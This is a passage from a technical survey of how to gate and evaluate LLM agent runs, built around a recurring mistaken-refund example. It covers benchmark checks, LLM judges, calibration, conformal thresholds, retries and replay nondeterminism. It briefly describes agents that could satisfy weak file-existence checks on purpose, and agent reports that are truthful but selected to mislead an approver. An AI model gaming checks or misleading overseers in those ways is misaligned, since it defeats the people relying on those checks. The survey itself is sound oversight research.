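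Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, adapted this environment to the work of a wealth manager's assistant. Milsom objected that some of the original checks awarded credit because a file existed or a keyword appeared in the trace, and that a few checks with high weights reveal little about where a run went wrong. The new benchmark has 12 tasks, each in a brief and a detailed version, with three to five checks per task. The checks are of five kinds:

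- **Access:** the agent opened the right files or records.
- **Computation:** its figures match the grader's own calculation.
- **Deliverable:** the right file is in the right place, with the required columns or wording.
- **Communication:** the agent sent the required message or invitation.
- **State of other tools:** for example, a ticket in the project tracker is marked as done.

All of the checks concern things an outsider can observe, so none tests whether the agent "understood" a spreadsheet, for example. Most use the final state of the files and services, though the access checks also use the trace.

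For example, the task of preparing a year-end tax summary has four checks. The first looks in the trace for evidence that the agent opened the client's income, gains and dividends files. The second adds up those files and compares the totals with the report, within a tolerance of one millionth. The third checks that the report exists at the specified path. The fourth requires three named columns, amounts with exactly two decimal places, and no leftover placeholders. The order of the rows doesn't matter. Code can decide all four checks, and the benchmark uses a judge only for yes/no questions about chat messages.

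Milsom ran GPT-4o on the brief versions, where it scored 24 out of 49 (49.0%) and completed two of the 12 tasks. On 12 of TheAgentCompany's finance tasks, it scored 8 out of 54 (14.8%) and completed none. Milsom describes these totals as checks passed, but they seem to count points, because the results list a net-worth task with three checks worth four points in total as two out of four.

Milsom attributes the higher score to finer checks rather than easier tasks, but the experiment can't separate the two because the tasks also differed. The evidence that the checks help with diagnosis is better. On a task that involved adding up a client's assets, the agent scored one out of five because it never opened the three source files. A bare "fail" would not have distinguished this from an arithmetic error.

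### What "the file exists and is non-empty" establishes

In *ProgramGym*, where agents reproduce existing programs, the machine checks are far stricter for the implementation stage than for analysis and review.

| Stage | Machine-checked conditions |
|---|---|
| Analysis | `analysis.md` exists and is non-empty |
| Implementation | `delivery.md` exists and is non-empty; tracked files have no uncommitted changes; the build script is in version control; a clean copy of the source builds an executable |
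| Review | `review.md` exists and is non-empty |

The build runs outside the agent's workspace with a limit of 300 seconds. If it succeeds, the source is complete enough to compile, but the resulting program may still do the wrong thing. The conditions for analysis and review are much weaker. They catch a session that crashed before writing its report or saved it under the wrong name, but a file containing only the word "done" would pass, and an agent trying only to meet the criterion could write one deliberately.

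This matters most for the analysis, because ProgramGym removes the original program before implementation begins, and the implementing agent has to rely on the documentation and the analyst's report. If the report omits an important behaviour, the agent can learn of it only from a review.

The same project is much stricter about the tests it generates for its training tasks. It keeps a test only if it meets four conditions:

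1. The original program passes it.
2. Two runs on the original program give the same result.
3. A dummy program that produces no meaningful output fails it.
4. A scan with 37 rules finds no serious weakness in it.

The scan rejects a test that asserts only that the program exited without an error code. It also warns about any test that checks that a file exists but doesn't check its contents or size. In one module, the repairs prompted by these checks raised the share of tests that passed the scan from 0% to 98.3%, and cut the share that accepted the dummy program from 1.41% to zero.

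Developers can test a stage criterion in the same way, by giving it outputs whose correct verdict they already know. The refund rule should accept a plan for $38 and reject both a plan for $4,417 and an empty plan. ProgramGym's condition for the analysis would fail this test because it accepts the one-word report. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a criterion that rejects an empty output may still accept a subtly wrong one.

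### Tests that reject correct work

Stricter criteria have a downside. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of a benchmark in which models try to fix reported problems in open-source software. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests. Its fix counts only if it passes tests from the original developers' fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

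OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original developers chose that name, but the description doesn't include it, so a correct fix with any other name fails. In another, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function while the tests cover three, so a model could fix the described fault and still fail.

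The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. That is still a lot, given that three software engineers had independently examined each candidate problem in 2024 to remove these flaws.

False fails can also distort comparisons between models, because a criterion that is too narrow can favor models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a problem they had seen during training, because they had learned details that the description left out. On one problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which the model had learned from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but audited it for flaws too after the best pass rate on its public tasks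 rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How far to trust a judge

A judge that gives the same verdict twice can still be wrong. In Im's study, the judge was a small model that read the conversation and the log of tool calls. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a correct answer. The judge repeated its own verdict in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

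Im used the 120 human-labelled episodes to estimate how often each method was wrong about whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The figures are shares of all episodes.

| Method | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Judge with the policy document | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Rule comparing expected and actual database changes | 21.6% | 1.9% |

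Most of the judge's errors were false passes, and giving it the policy made little difference. It passed all 11 of the labelled episodes in which the agent had made a database change that the policy ruled out. The strongest model that Im tried as a judge passed six of them. When given the policy document, that model failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes.

The rule in the last row uses no model and checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was nearly guaranteed, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change. People judged the decision to change or not change the database to be wrong in 53 episodes. The rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and the judges caught between six and nine, with or without the policy. The rule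 would also pass the $4,417 refund, since the task called for a payment and the agent made one.

Simple percentages of agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose that 90 of 100 refund plans are sound and a judge passes them all. It agrees with a careful reviewer 90% of the time but has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two says "pass". For this judge both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 models as judges and found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 percentage points in every case. They also found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where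 it appears in the input. That is a greater concern when a judge compares two answers than when it checks one output against a rule. The old problem of judges favouring longer answers had almost disappeared.

More specific rules seem to help judges agree. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, gave two judges the same written decision rules. They agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Three people who applied those rules to a sample of 1,000 agreed with each other almost as well. The two judges agreed less often, 92.4% of the time, when prompts disguised the misconduct. By contrast, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges score factual correctness. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries, which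 is below the usual minimum of 0.67. The two benchmarks differ in much more than their rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a developer can't assume that a judge that works well at one stage will work at the next.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a judge gives no clear verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats unreadable verdicts and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability, along with its accuracy and biases. Im called the judge twice per episode and counted a split decision as a pass. This rule affected only about 2% of episodes and barely changed the results. At a gate before a payment, though, an unclear verdict should count as a fail.

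### Unforeseen routes and partial credit

The function name that OpenAI's auditors found in the tests is a typical example of a criterion rejecting a valid route that its author did not foresee. In the refund run, a rule that requires a call to the order database would likewise reject an agent that took the correct price from the customer's invoice. The rule that compares the two amounts avoids this problem.

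Some requirements concern the steps an agent takes as well as the result. If the shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before a payment, a run that skips this step should fail even if the amount is correct. Developers should check the agent's steps only for rules of this kind and otherwise let it choose how to do the task.

Milsom's benchmark deals with unforeseen routes partly through its scoring. On some tasks, an agent whose final file is completely correct also receives the points for opening the inputs, even if the grader found no sign in the trace that it opened them. This is fair to an agent that reached the files in an unexpected way, but it means the access points no longer prove that the agent opened anything, so someone diagnosing a problem should check the trace.

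The gap between partial credit and full completion is even wider in ProgramGym's results than on OSWorld 2.0. In ProgramGym's own harness, a fine-tuned version of the model Qwen3.8-27B passed an average of 56.25% of the tests per task, but it passed all the tests in only 0.5% of tasks (one of 200). The average and the share of nearly complete tasks can even move in opposite directions. In a standard harness, fine-tuning raised the model's average from 34.87% to 42.84%, while the share of tasks with at least 95% of tests passed fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. That drop, from seven tasks to three, could be chance, but the average alone would not have shown it.

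Partial credit also depends on someone's choice of weights. With equal weights for its five stages, the refund run would earn 40% for reading the request and finding the order, even though it cost the shop $4,379. A gate can't use this score, because the harness has to either issue the payment or hold it. The developer can still record partial credit for the whole run, but should make the rule about the amount a condition that points from other stages can't offset.

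## Confidence thresholds and several gates in a row

The rule that compares the planned refund with the order price gives a definite answer, but many questions in a run have no such rule. For example, a shop's agent may have to decide whether a customer's complaint counts as a defect under the returns policy. A developer could let the agent continue when it is probably right and send doubtful cases to a person. For this, the harness needs a probability that the agent is right and a cut-off.

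### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an output is correct. At a confidence gate, the harness continues if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise holds the run for review.

A source of confidence is calibrated if, among all the outputs to which it gives confidence p, a share p are correct:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p.

If an agent plans 100 refunds with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of the plans should be sound. Researchers usually measure the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the outputs into bins by confidence and calculate

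ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, n is the total, accuracy_b is the share of the bin that is correct, and confidence_b is the bin's average confidence. An agent that always reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.3.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a calibrated confidence score can still be useless. If 90% of refund plans are sound and the agent reports 0.9 for every plan, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the good plans from the bad. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

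### Where the number comes from

| Source | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The harness asks the model how likely it is to be right | Models often overstate it |
| Token probabilities | Software calculates how probable the model's words were, given its input | Many commercial models do not disclose them |
| Agreement among samples | The agent does the task several times, and the harness compares the results | The cost multiplies, and all the samples can share an error |
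| A trained scorer | A separate model learns from labelled runs to predict failure | It needs labelled runs and may not suit another agent |

Any of these could miss the faulty refund plan. The digits 4417 appear in the agent's input, so the model may copy them with high probability even though they are wrong. The agent could also mistake the order number for the amount in all eight attempts at the plan.

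Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in five open-weight models on three sets of difficult research questions, with eight runs per question. The confidence a model stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every token measure in all 15 combinations of model and question set. They also tested agreement among the eight runs for two of the models. Agreement did worse than stated confidence on the two web-browsing sets but better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

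Halfway through a run, though, none of the stated or token-based measures had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which they detected in 86.8% of runs on one browsing set. In one successful run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who later became an ambassador. It reported confidence of 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% at its first four searches. The fourth search led to the right man, and the agent finished at 95%. A threshold of 60% would have stopped the run before that search.

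One recommendation is to use the confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to start again. That is reasonable for research, where abandoning a search does no harm, but a shop has to decide whether to pay $4,417 before the run ends.

A trained scorer can use more of the run. The one in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities of every action, not just the last. But a scorer that is accurate for one agent can be wrong for the agent that replaces it. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the relation between predicted confidence and actual success changes when the overall success rate changes. A team that replaces its model should therefore check the scorer again.

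### Measured calibration in multi-step agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The second agent inspected the patch but could not run the tests.

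| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Tests that reject correct patches could explain some of the difference. To explain all of it, the tests would have to give the wrong result for at least a third of the patches.

With a threshold of 0.7, a gate based on these estimates would have accepted 72% of the failed patches. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered this to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. Rescaling the original estimates to match past success rates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but with 100 tasks the differences could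 be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the runs. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a run was a quarter complete to 17% when it was three-quarters complete. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a fixed threshold would mostly have measured how long the agent had been working.

These models date from late 2025. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that require facts from several articles. It answered 71.7% correctly, but its estimates of its chances of success were too high at every step, by an average of 24.5 percentage points early in the run and 60.8 points late. The late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

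They ran a longer test in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps to complete a chore. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded in 51.4% of 512 attempts. Its forecasts of success were 11.7 points too low in the first ten steps and 42.0 points too high in the last ten. Its confidence in each individual action was too low throughout, so checking one of these two measures would not have shown a developer the error in the other.

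The step count alone predicted success better than Qwen's forecasts did (AUROC 0.755 against 0.533), because failing attempts tended to run on towards the limit. For another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so higher confidence went with failure. Recalibration reduced that model's calibration error to zero, but only by replacing its forecasts with nearly the same low number every time, which a gate could not use to separate likely successes from likely failures.

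### A threshold from costs

Suppose an output is correct with probability p, a missed error costs L, and a review costs R. If the harness continues without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Continuing is cheaper if

(1 − p)L < R, or p > 1 − R/L.

This is a version of the reject rule Chow published in 1970. It assumes the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer finds only a share d of them, a review is worth less and the threshold falls to 1 − R/(dL).

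For the refund, let a review cost $5. The loss from the missed error is the overpayment, $4,417 − $38 = $4,379. The threshold is then

1 − 5/4,379 = 0.9989.

An agent that reports 0.999 passes this gate. If such an agent is right only 95% of the time, the shop accepts an expected loss of 0.05 × $4,379, or $219, to save $5. The formula is correct, but the reported 0.999 is too high. To show with 95% confidence that reports of 0.999 are right at least 99.89% of the time, the shop would need about 2,600 such cases without an error.

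Reducing L would be easier. If the payment tool refuses any amount above the order price, the most the shop can lose on this order is $38, and the threshold falls to 0.868. An agent that is right 95% of the time can then go ahead, with an expected loss of $1.90.

Because the threshold depends on L, each type of action needs its own threshold. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated runs of 20 actions, some harmless reads and others irreversible. When a gate chose which actions to check only by their probability of failure, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect. CASEL's method also factors in the consequences, whether the action is reversible, and the resources each kind of check needs. It reduced the figure to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions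 to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

The simulation used assumed values for the effectiveness of each check, including a 96% error-removal rate for human approval. It therefore compares ways of allocating scrutiny but does not measure how well real reviewers perform. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each run a total risk budget, which raised the share of harmful runs to 11.82%. Once a run had used up its budget, the gate directed its scrutiny to low-risk actions near the end.

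### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold from past cases so that the average risk stays below a chosen limit. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to whole agent runs:

1. The developer collects n past runs and audits each one for faults.
2. Software gives each run a risk score, which combines the scores of its steps.
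3. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the runs, k, that the gate would have accepted despite a fault.
4. The developer chooses the loosest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the risk limit.

For example, with 199 audited runs and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 1. A $5 review of the refund pays for itself at an error rate of 0.114%. Using that rate as the limit would require at least 875 audited runs with no accepted faults.

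The scores need not be calibrated. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that poor scores tend to produce overly cautious thresholds, which reduce efficiency rather than safety. Good average calibration does not guarantee safety, and *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own gate.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the past runs and the next one must behave as if they came from the same pool in random order. A new model, a change in prices or a customer who has learned to exploit the agent would violate it. The steps within a run also depend on one another, so Opoku and Banahene treat the whole run as one case, and Zhang and colleagues use only one action from each run for calibration.

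The guarantee covers the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty, which is easy to mistake for the share of accepted runs that are faulty. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and answers two of those 10 incorrectly. The two errors are 2% of all questions but 20% of the accepted ones.

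*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to decide whether a phone agent may carry out each tap or keystroke. The paper describes a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the gate lets through only one action in ten, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful without exceeding the limit.

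Zhang and colleagues bound the average harm among executed actions with 90% confidence, but this takes far more data. Even with 40,000 simulated records, they could not certify a limit below 0.014 on their scale from 0 to 1, because the allowance for sampling error alone was about 0.010.

Some methods make no assumptions about where the cases come from. One is Conformal Decision Theory, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses to control average risk over the long run. A shop could meet a target for average risk and still lose $4,379 on its first bad refund.

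A guarantee for each stage does not give the same guarantee for the whole run. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) gives the example of three independent stages that each meet their target 90% of the time, so all three do so together only 72.9% of the time. To address this, Kotte calibrates one threshold on the worst score among the stages. On a pipeline that finds and classifies names in news text, this method met the joint target in 96.4% of cases against a goal of 90%, but in only 76.6% against a goal of 80%. Kotte did not test it on an agent.

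### Five gates in a row

Suppose each of the five refund stages produces a faulty output 5% of the time, and each has a gate that catches 80% of faulty outputs and rejects 4% of sound ones. Assume for now that all these errors are independent.

Without gates, 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of runs are sound. With gates, a stage passes if it is sound and the gate accepts it (0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912), or if it is faulty and the gate misses the fault (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010). A stage therefore passes with probability 0.922, and 0.922⁵ = 66.6% of runs pass every gate. Runs that are sound and pass every gate make up 0.912⁵ = 63.1% of all runs, so 94.7% of the runs that pass are sound.

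The result for 1,000 runs is:

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every gate | 631 | 35 | 666 |
| Stopped at a gate | 143 | 191 | 334 |
| Total | 774 | 226 | 1,000 |

The gates stop most of the faulty runs. Each gate rejects only 4% of sound outputs, but together the gates also stop 18.5% of the sound runs. If every stopped run needs a $5 review, the reviews cost $1,670 and catch 191 faulty runs. They save money if a faulty run costs the shop more than about $9 on average.

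Independence is unrealistic, since an agent that plans the wrong refund will usually also pay it. Lin and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example in which one coin toss decides two steps, so each succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, half the runs are sound. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, no run is sound. Multiplying the two success rates gives a quarter in both cases.

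In ALFWorld, a step counted as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of no errors, but 62.2% of runs actually had none in those steps. Mistakes were concentrated in certain runs, so more of the others were error-free.

Dependence between the gates is more dangerous. Suppose a wrong amount appears in both the plan and the payment request, and a separate judge checks each. Two independent judges that each catch 80% of such faults would both miss 4% of them. If the judges use the same model and read the same incomplete evidence, they may miss the same 20%.

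Even if the gates' errors are not independent, at most 5% of all runs can pass all five gates with a fault, because each gate passes a faulty output in at most 1% of runs. The actual figure may be lower, since a refund has to pass every gate and one run can therefore contain several faults. Sun and colleagues can add their risks to get an exact total because they study a cascade, in which a question moves from model to model only until one accepts it.

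Instead of putting a gate at each stage, a developer might combine the stages' confidence values into one number for the run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers using the last value, the lowest or the average. If the refund agent reported 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.98, the last value (0.98) and the average (0.91) would both hide the doubtful plan, while the lowest (0.60) would reveal it. The lowest value suits runs that one bad stage is enough to ruin, such as the refund, but not a research task where the agent can recover.

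### Retries

Developers often let an agent try again after a gate rejects its work. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the task and submits a wrong output every time. A noisy judge that rejects each one with probability 0.8 will accept one of them within three tries with probability

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

Within ten tries, the probability is 89.3%, assuming the judge's errors are independent across tries. A judge that nearly always repeats its verdict, as Im's did, would keep rejecting an identical output, but an agent that rewrites its explanation gives the judge a new chance to make a mistake. A rule in code that compares $4,417 with $38 will reject the plan every time.

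Retries work much better if the agent's errors are occasional. Suppose the agent in the five-gate example gets three tries at each stage, and each try is a fresh attempt with a 5% chance of a fault. Out of 1,000 runs, 998 now finish. The number of sound finished runs rises from 631 to 945, and the number of faulty ones from 35 to 53. The share of finished runs that are sound stays at 94.7%, because each accepted output has passed the same gate.

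More tries cannot improve that share. If an attempt is sound with probability a, and the gate accepts sound outputs at rate s and faulty ones at rate f, the sound share of accepted outputs is

as / (as + (1 − a)f).

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. With these gates, an agent that is right 95% of the time at a stage ends up with 98.9% sound outputs there, and one that is right half the time ends up with 82.8%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so extra attempts could not make them match a sufficiently strong model. With a penalty for false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

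A retry limit should therefore depend on why the agent fails. A second attempt is useful after a slip, but repeated rejections at the same stage suggest that the agent has misunderstood the task. The harness should then send the case to a person before the judge mistakenly passes one of the attempts. The record should include the rejected attempts, because a pass on the first try is better evidence that the work is correct than a pass on the fifth.

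### From passed stages to a sound run

A developer who sees five passes may conclude that the run was sound. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Every mistake in the run appears in the output of some stage.
2. The criterion for that stage detects it.
3. A run made up of sound stages is itself sound.

The first premise fails when the agent leaves something out. Suppose the customer has already received a $38 refund by telephone, recorded in a separate system. If no stage searches for earlier refunds, the agent can read the request correctly, find the right order, plan and pay the right amount, and write an accurate message, but the shop will have paid the refund twice.

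The premise is false more often if the developer checks only the final answer. Opoku and Banahene note that this answer can look fine despite an earlier error.

The second premise is about false passes, and no gate that relies on judgement satisfies it completely. Some failures leave little for a criterion to detect. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by programming agents. In 40 of them, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first change to the code. The other seven showed no such sign, so a criterion that looked for error messages would have passed them. In those runs, the agent usually just submitted a patch that did not solve the problem.

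The third premise can fail even when the criteria for each individual stage are perfect. Suppose a $38 item arrives broken, and the shop's policy entitles the customer to either a refund or a replacement. The agent refunds the $38 in one stage and orders a replacement in another. Both stages pass because the policy allows each remedy for a broken item, but the customer now has both remedies and the shop has lost an extra $38.

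The premise holds if we redefine a sound stage as one that is right given everything before it. The replacement was then not sound, because the agent had already paid the refund. Lin and colleagues discuss a similar definition, in which a step is correct only if the run can still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, but nobody can tell whether a step is correct from that step alone. The criterion for each stage would have to cover the history of the whole run.

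*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that an action can pass every check against its reasons when those reasons are individually true but were selected to mislead. For example, an agent asking a manager to approve an exception might truthfully report that the customer has shopped there for six years and that the parcel was late, but leave out the customer's three earlier refunds.

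Passing every gate is therefore evidence that a run was sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on the gates' error rates. In the five-gate example, passing all five raises the probability that a run was sound from 77.4% to 94.7%, but that calculation assumes the first and third premises. A developer can address the third with a criterion for the whole run, such as a rule that refunds and replacements together must not exceed what the customer paid. The harness should apply this rule before each payment or shipment, using the totals so far. For mistakes that no criterion covers, the shop needs people to examine a random sample of the runs that passed. If the example's figures were right, these reviewers would find about five faulty runs in every hundred. A much higher number would mean that the gates are weaker than the developer thought or that the stages leave something out.

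## Replaying a recorded run

To find out whether a spending limit would have stopped the $4,417 refund, a developer has to start the test from what happened in the recorded run. Sending the customer's message to the agent again may not answer the question, because the agent could plan the correct amount the second time.

### Four operations called replay

Developers use the word "replay" for four different operations on a past run.

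| Operation | What stays fixed | What runs anew | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Everything | Nothing | A reader's time | What did the agent do? |
| Full replay | Every model response and tool result | The harness code between the calls | Very little computing, no model calls | Does the harness still handle this run in the same way? |
| Cut-point replay | The results that the developer chooses to take from the record | The other calls, with new code if wanted | The live calls only | Would this change have made a difference in this run? |
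| Live continuation | The state in the checkpoint | Every model and tool call after it | Model calls for the rest of the run, and any side effects | What might the agent do from here? |

The fork operation in DBOS continues a run from a chosen step with live model calls. If an agent fails because the model returned malformed output, the developer can correct the prompt and rerun that step. The fork reproduces only the state before the step, so the model may return something different even with the old prompt. The documentation nevertheless describes this as reproducing the failure deterministically.

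The names of replay modes can be misleading. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes recording software with five replay modes, three of which run nothing. The software's "exact" mode only reports whether the record has a fixed software environment and a random seed for every model call. Its "semantic" mode compares the wording of responses, not their meaning. A replay reported as successful may therefore not have rerun any calls, so it helps to check which ones ran.

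### Why running the agent again rarely repeats the run

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software then turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score y_i has the probability

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software picks that token. The same model should then give the same output for the same input.

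Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the 100 college mathematics questions, and never produced identical text all ten times. The paper also compares a "best" score, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, with a "worst" score, which counts it only if all of them did. It reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between these scores, but no two runs differed by that much. These models are now old, but servers still share work between customers in the way the team suspected caused the variation.

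Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this happens. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors, add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they significantly affect tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but have almost no effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

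In the lab's main experiment, a model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

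Other hidden conditions can also change the output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied requests sent one at a time and attributed differences between their outputs to prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier computation for the opening part of a prompt. In *Dating the Model* (2026), the hidden input was the current date in the model's instructions. The outputs were identical once the researchers held the date fixed.

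Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent's tools can return different results on a rerun. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a random seed can't keep a database row fixed or prevent a timeout. In the refund example, the agent would find a $4,417 refund already on the order during a rerun and might reply that the shop has already paid.

Small differences then grow as the run continues. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks from three models in two harnesses. At temperature zero, the score of one model in one harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten repetitions. For another model, runs first differed at a median of token 56 at temperature zero and token 5 at its usual setting, so the lower temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it. In one pair of runs, the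 model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens before one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The run that searched the single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

The agents' actions also differ between runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeated 100 tasks ten times with each of four models. For a Llama model, the average agreement between two runs was 38% at the first step and 13% at the third. Much more consistent agents still diverge over long runs. If a rerun has a 98% chance of matching the original at each step, it has a 90% chance of matching every step of a five-step run but only a 45% chance for a 40-step run.

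### Deterministic inference in 2026

Operators who run a model themselves can now make its output repeatable with the batch-invariant modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels.

Deterministic inference is slower. In the lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the default kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch of eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

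Several teams have since reduced the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep the fast kernels but always give them inputs of the same shape. Their server processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a fixed size during generation. For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun, which is still about two-thirds longer than with standard kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, claims "minimal performance overhead" for batch-invariant kernels built for that model. *Detent* (2026) claims nearly standard speed for a method that chooses between batch-invariant kernels independently of the batch.

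These guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how the server divides a model among processors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained bit-for-bit identical results with similar conditions held fixed. A company that buys access to a hosted model usually can't control these conditions and may not know when they change, so it needs to record the model's responses if it wants to reproduce a run.

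### How Chronicle matches calls to records

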